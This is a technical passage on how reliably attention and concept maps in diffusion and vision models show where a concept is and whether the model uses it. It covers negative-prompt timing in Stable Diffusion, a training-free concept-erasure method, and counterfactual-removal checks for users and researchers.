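Stable Diffusion offers a natural experiment on what a word's map means. Users can write a negative prompt that lists what they don't want in the picture. At every step, the model estimates the noise once with the ordinary prompt p₊ and once with the negative prompt p₋, then combines the two estimates:

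ε̂ = (1 + w) ε(p₊) − w ε(p₋)

The number w sets the guidance strength. Words in the negative prompt also have cross-attention maps, so the same word has a map whether the user wants the object in the image or wants to keep it out.

Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, generated images in 30 steps and drew a separate map for each step, whereas DAAM adds the maps together. The map for "glasses" settled on the woman's head within the first four steps when the word was in the ordinary prompt, but didn't reach it until the eighth when the word was in the negative prompt. The two prompts interact only through the subtraction, so the negative word's map could reach the head only after the ordinary prompt had produced a face.

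Until then, the map for "glasses" was active in the wrong places. The researchers also compared the strength of each negative word's map with the strength of the map for the most closely related ordinary word, for example "glasses" with "woman". For nouns, the ratio averaged over their prompts and random seeds started near 1, before the picture contained either thing, and peaked at the fifth step. A strong response early in generation is therefore not evidence that the object is in the picture.

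The study also found that a word's map can be in the right place while the word has little effect on the image. In one attempt to remove a potted plant, the negative word's map reached the plant between steps 4 and 7, and the plant disappeared. In a failed attempt, the map reached the right corner only at step 8, when the object was almost complete, and the word changed only fine details. When Ban and colleagues varied the timing, negative prompts introduced after step 11 no longer removed the object.

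A negative prompt can also change the picture at a stage when the maps for negative words usually don't yet highlight the right place. Using "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps made the model draw glasses on a person who otherwise had none. The individual maps are hand-picked examples, but the timing results come from changing the prompt and observing the picture, so they are evidence about how the model uses the word.

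*Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) applies the same logic to adding concepts. It switches the prompt partway through generation and records whether the new concept appears. The maps in its example pictures were clearer when the switch came at a stage where insertion usually worked, and weaker where it seldom did. The evidence of influence comes from the prompt switch rather than the maps.

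### Deciding when before deciding where

Some methods determine separately whether a concept is present and where it is, instead of relying on one map for both. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for keeping image generators from drawing unwanted content. At each step, the method compares how the user's prompt changes the noise estimate with how the unwanted concept would change it, and intervenes only if the two changes point in sufficiently similar directions. It then uses attention maps to decide which parts of the picture to alter.

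Those maps assign each location to the best-matching of several sub-concepts, even if the match is weak. The earlier decision keeps this forced selection from affecting pictures unrelated to the unwanted concept. It serves a similar purpose to SAM 3's presence score but needs no additional training. It also compares effects on the model's output, which comes closer to showing what the model uses than comparing features does. Its threshold could still fail in the same way as a threshold on raw map scores. It also detects only that generation is heading towards a concept, so the finished picture may not contain it.

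### Checks for a careful user

A user can test whether a map reliably indicates a concept's presence by querying concepts known to be absent, including some that resemble things in the picture. Published work supports this check for trained segmenters. Liang and colleagues also distinguish false masks that cover the edited object from those that appear elsewhere. The same distinction would show whether a "dog" map had highlighted a cat or random parts of the picture. For ConceptAttention, the only support for the check is still the argument about softmax.

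The user can then change the query list. If the "dog" region disappears when "cat" is added, the original map showed only that "dog" was the best match among the original queries. Published results for CLIP support this check. Wysoczańska and colleagues call segmentation closed-world when the queries have to account for the whole image, which can be the case even if users can type any word.

Some evidence also supports reporting raw scores alongside the picture. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) tested RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the model's score changes. In one test, RISE produced a valid map for all 100 frames, but only four maps contained any positive evidence. Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 would have created bright regions in the other 96 too. A user comparing several maps can scale them all with one shared minimum and maximum, as *Temporal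 Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* does. For ConceptAttention, raw scores would show when the best match is weak, although their level also varies between images.

The argument alone is reason to score edges and interiors separately, for example by counting errors inside and outside a band that extends one patch to each side of the true outline. A halo up to one patch wide falls inside the band, while a hole in the middle of a large object falls outside it.

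The most informative check is to edit the object out of the picture and run the model again. The raw score for "cat" should fall where the cat was. Blacking out the region works poorly because the unnatural patch may itself affect the model's output. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises earlier findings that deletion tests mix the importance of the removed content with the effect of an unfamiliar input. *What Do They See?* (2026) tests driving models by removing one object at a time and filling the gap with realistic background.

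Realistic editing can remove a cat but leave its shadow or reflection. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) includes a removal tool that can erase these traces too. The editor may also make changes unrelated to the cat. To control for this, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) runs the same editor on the image with an instruction to preserve everything. A drop in the "cat" score counts only to the extent that it exceeds the drop after this empty edit.

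When a model gives an answer about an image, removing an object from the image directly tests whether the model uses that object, because we can see whether the answer changes. With ConceptAttention, removing the cat tests only whether the map responds to it. To test whether FLUX uses the features behind the map, a researcher would have to change them while FLUX generates an image. *DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit for text-to-image models, describes removing or zeroing features as a test of their causal role. A researcher could remove the "cat" direction from the patches that the map shades, remove a random direction of the same size as a control, and check whether the cat disappears only when the "cat" direction is removed. This experiment follows from the argument and has no published result for ConceptAttention.

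*ConceptSMILE* (2026) altered image regions related to medical concepts and measured how much the concept responses changed. The strength of the relationship between the alterations and the responses varied with the concept and the model, and it wasn't statistically significant on two eye-image datasets. A researcher would need to repeat this kind of test for many concepts.
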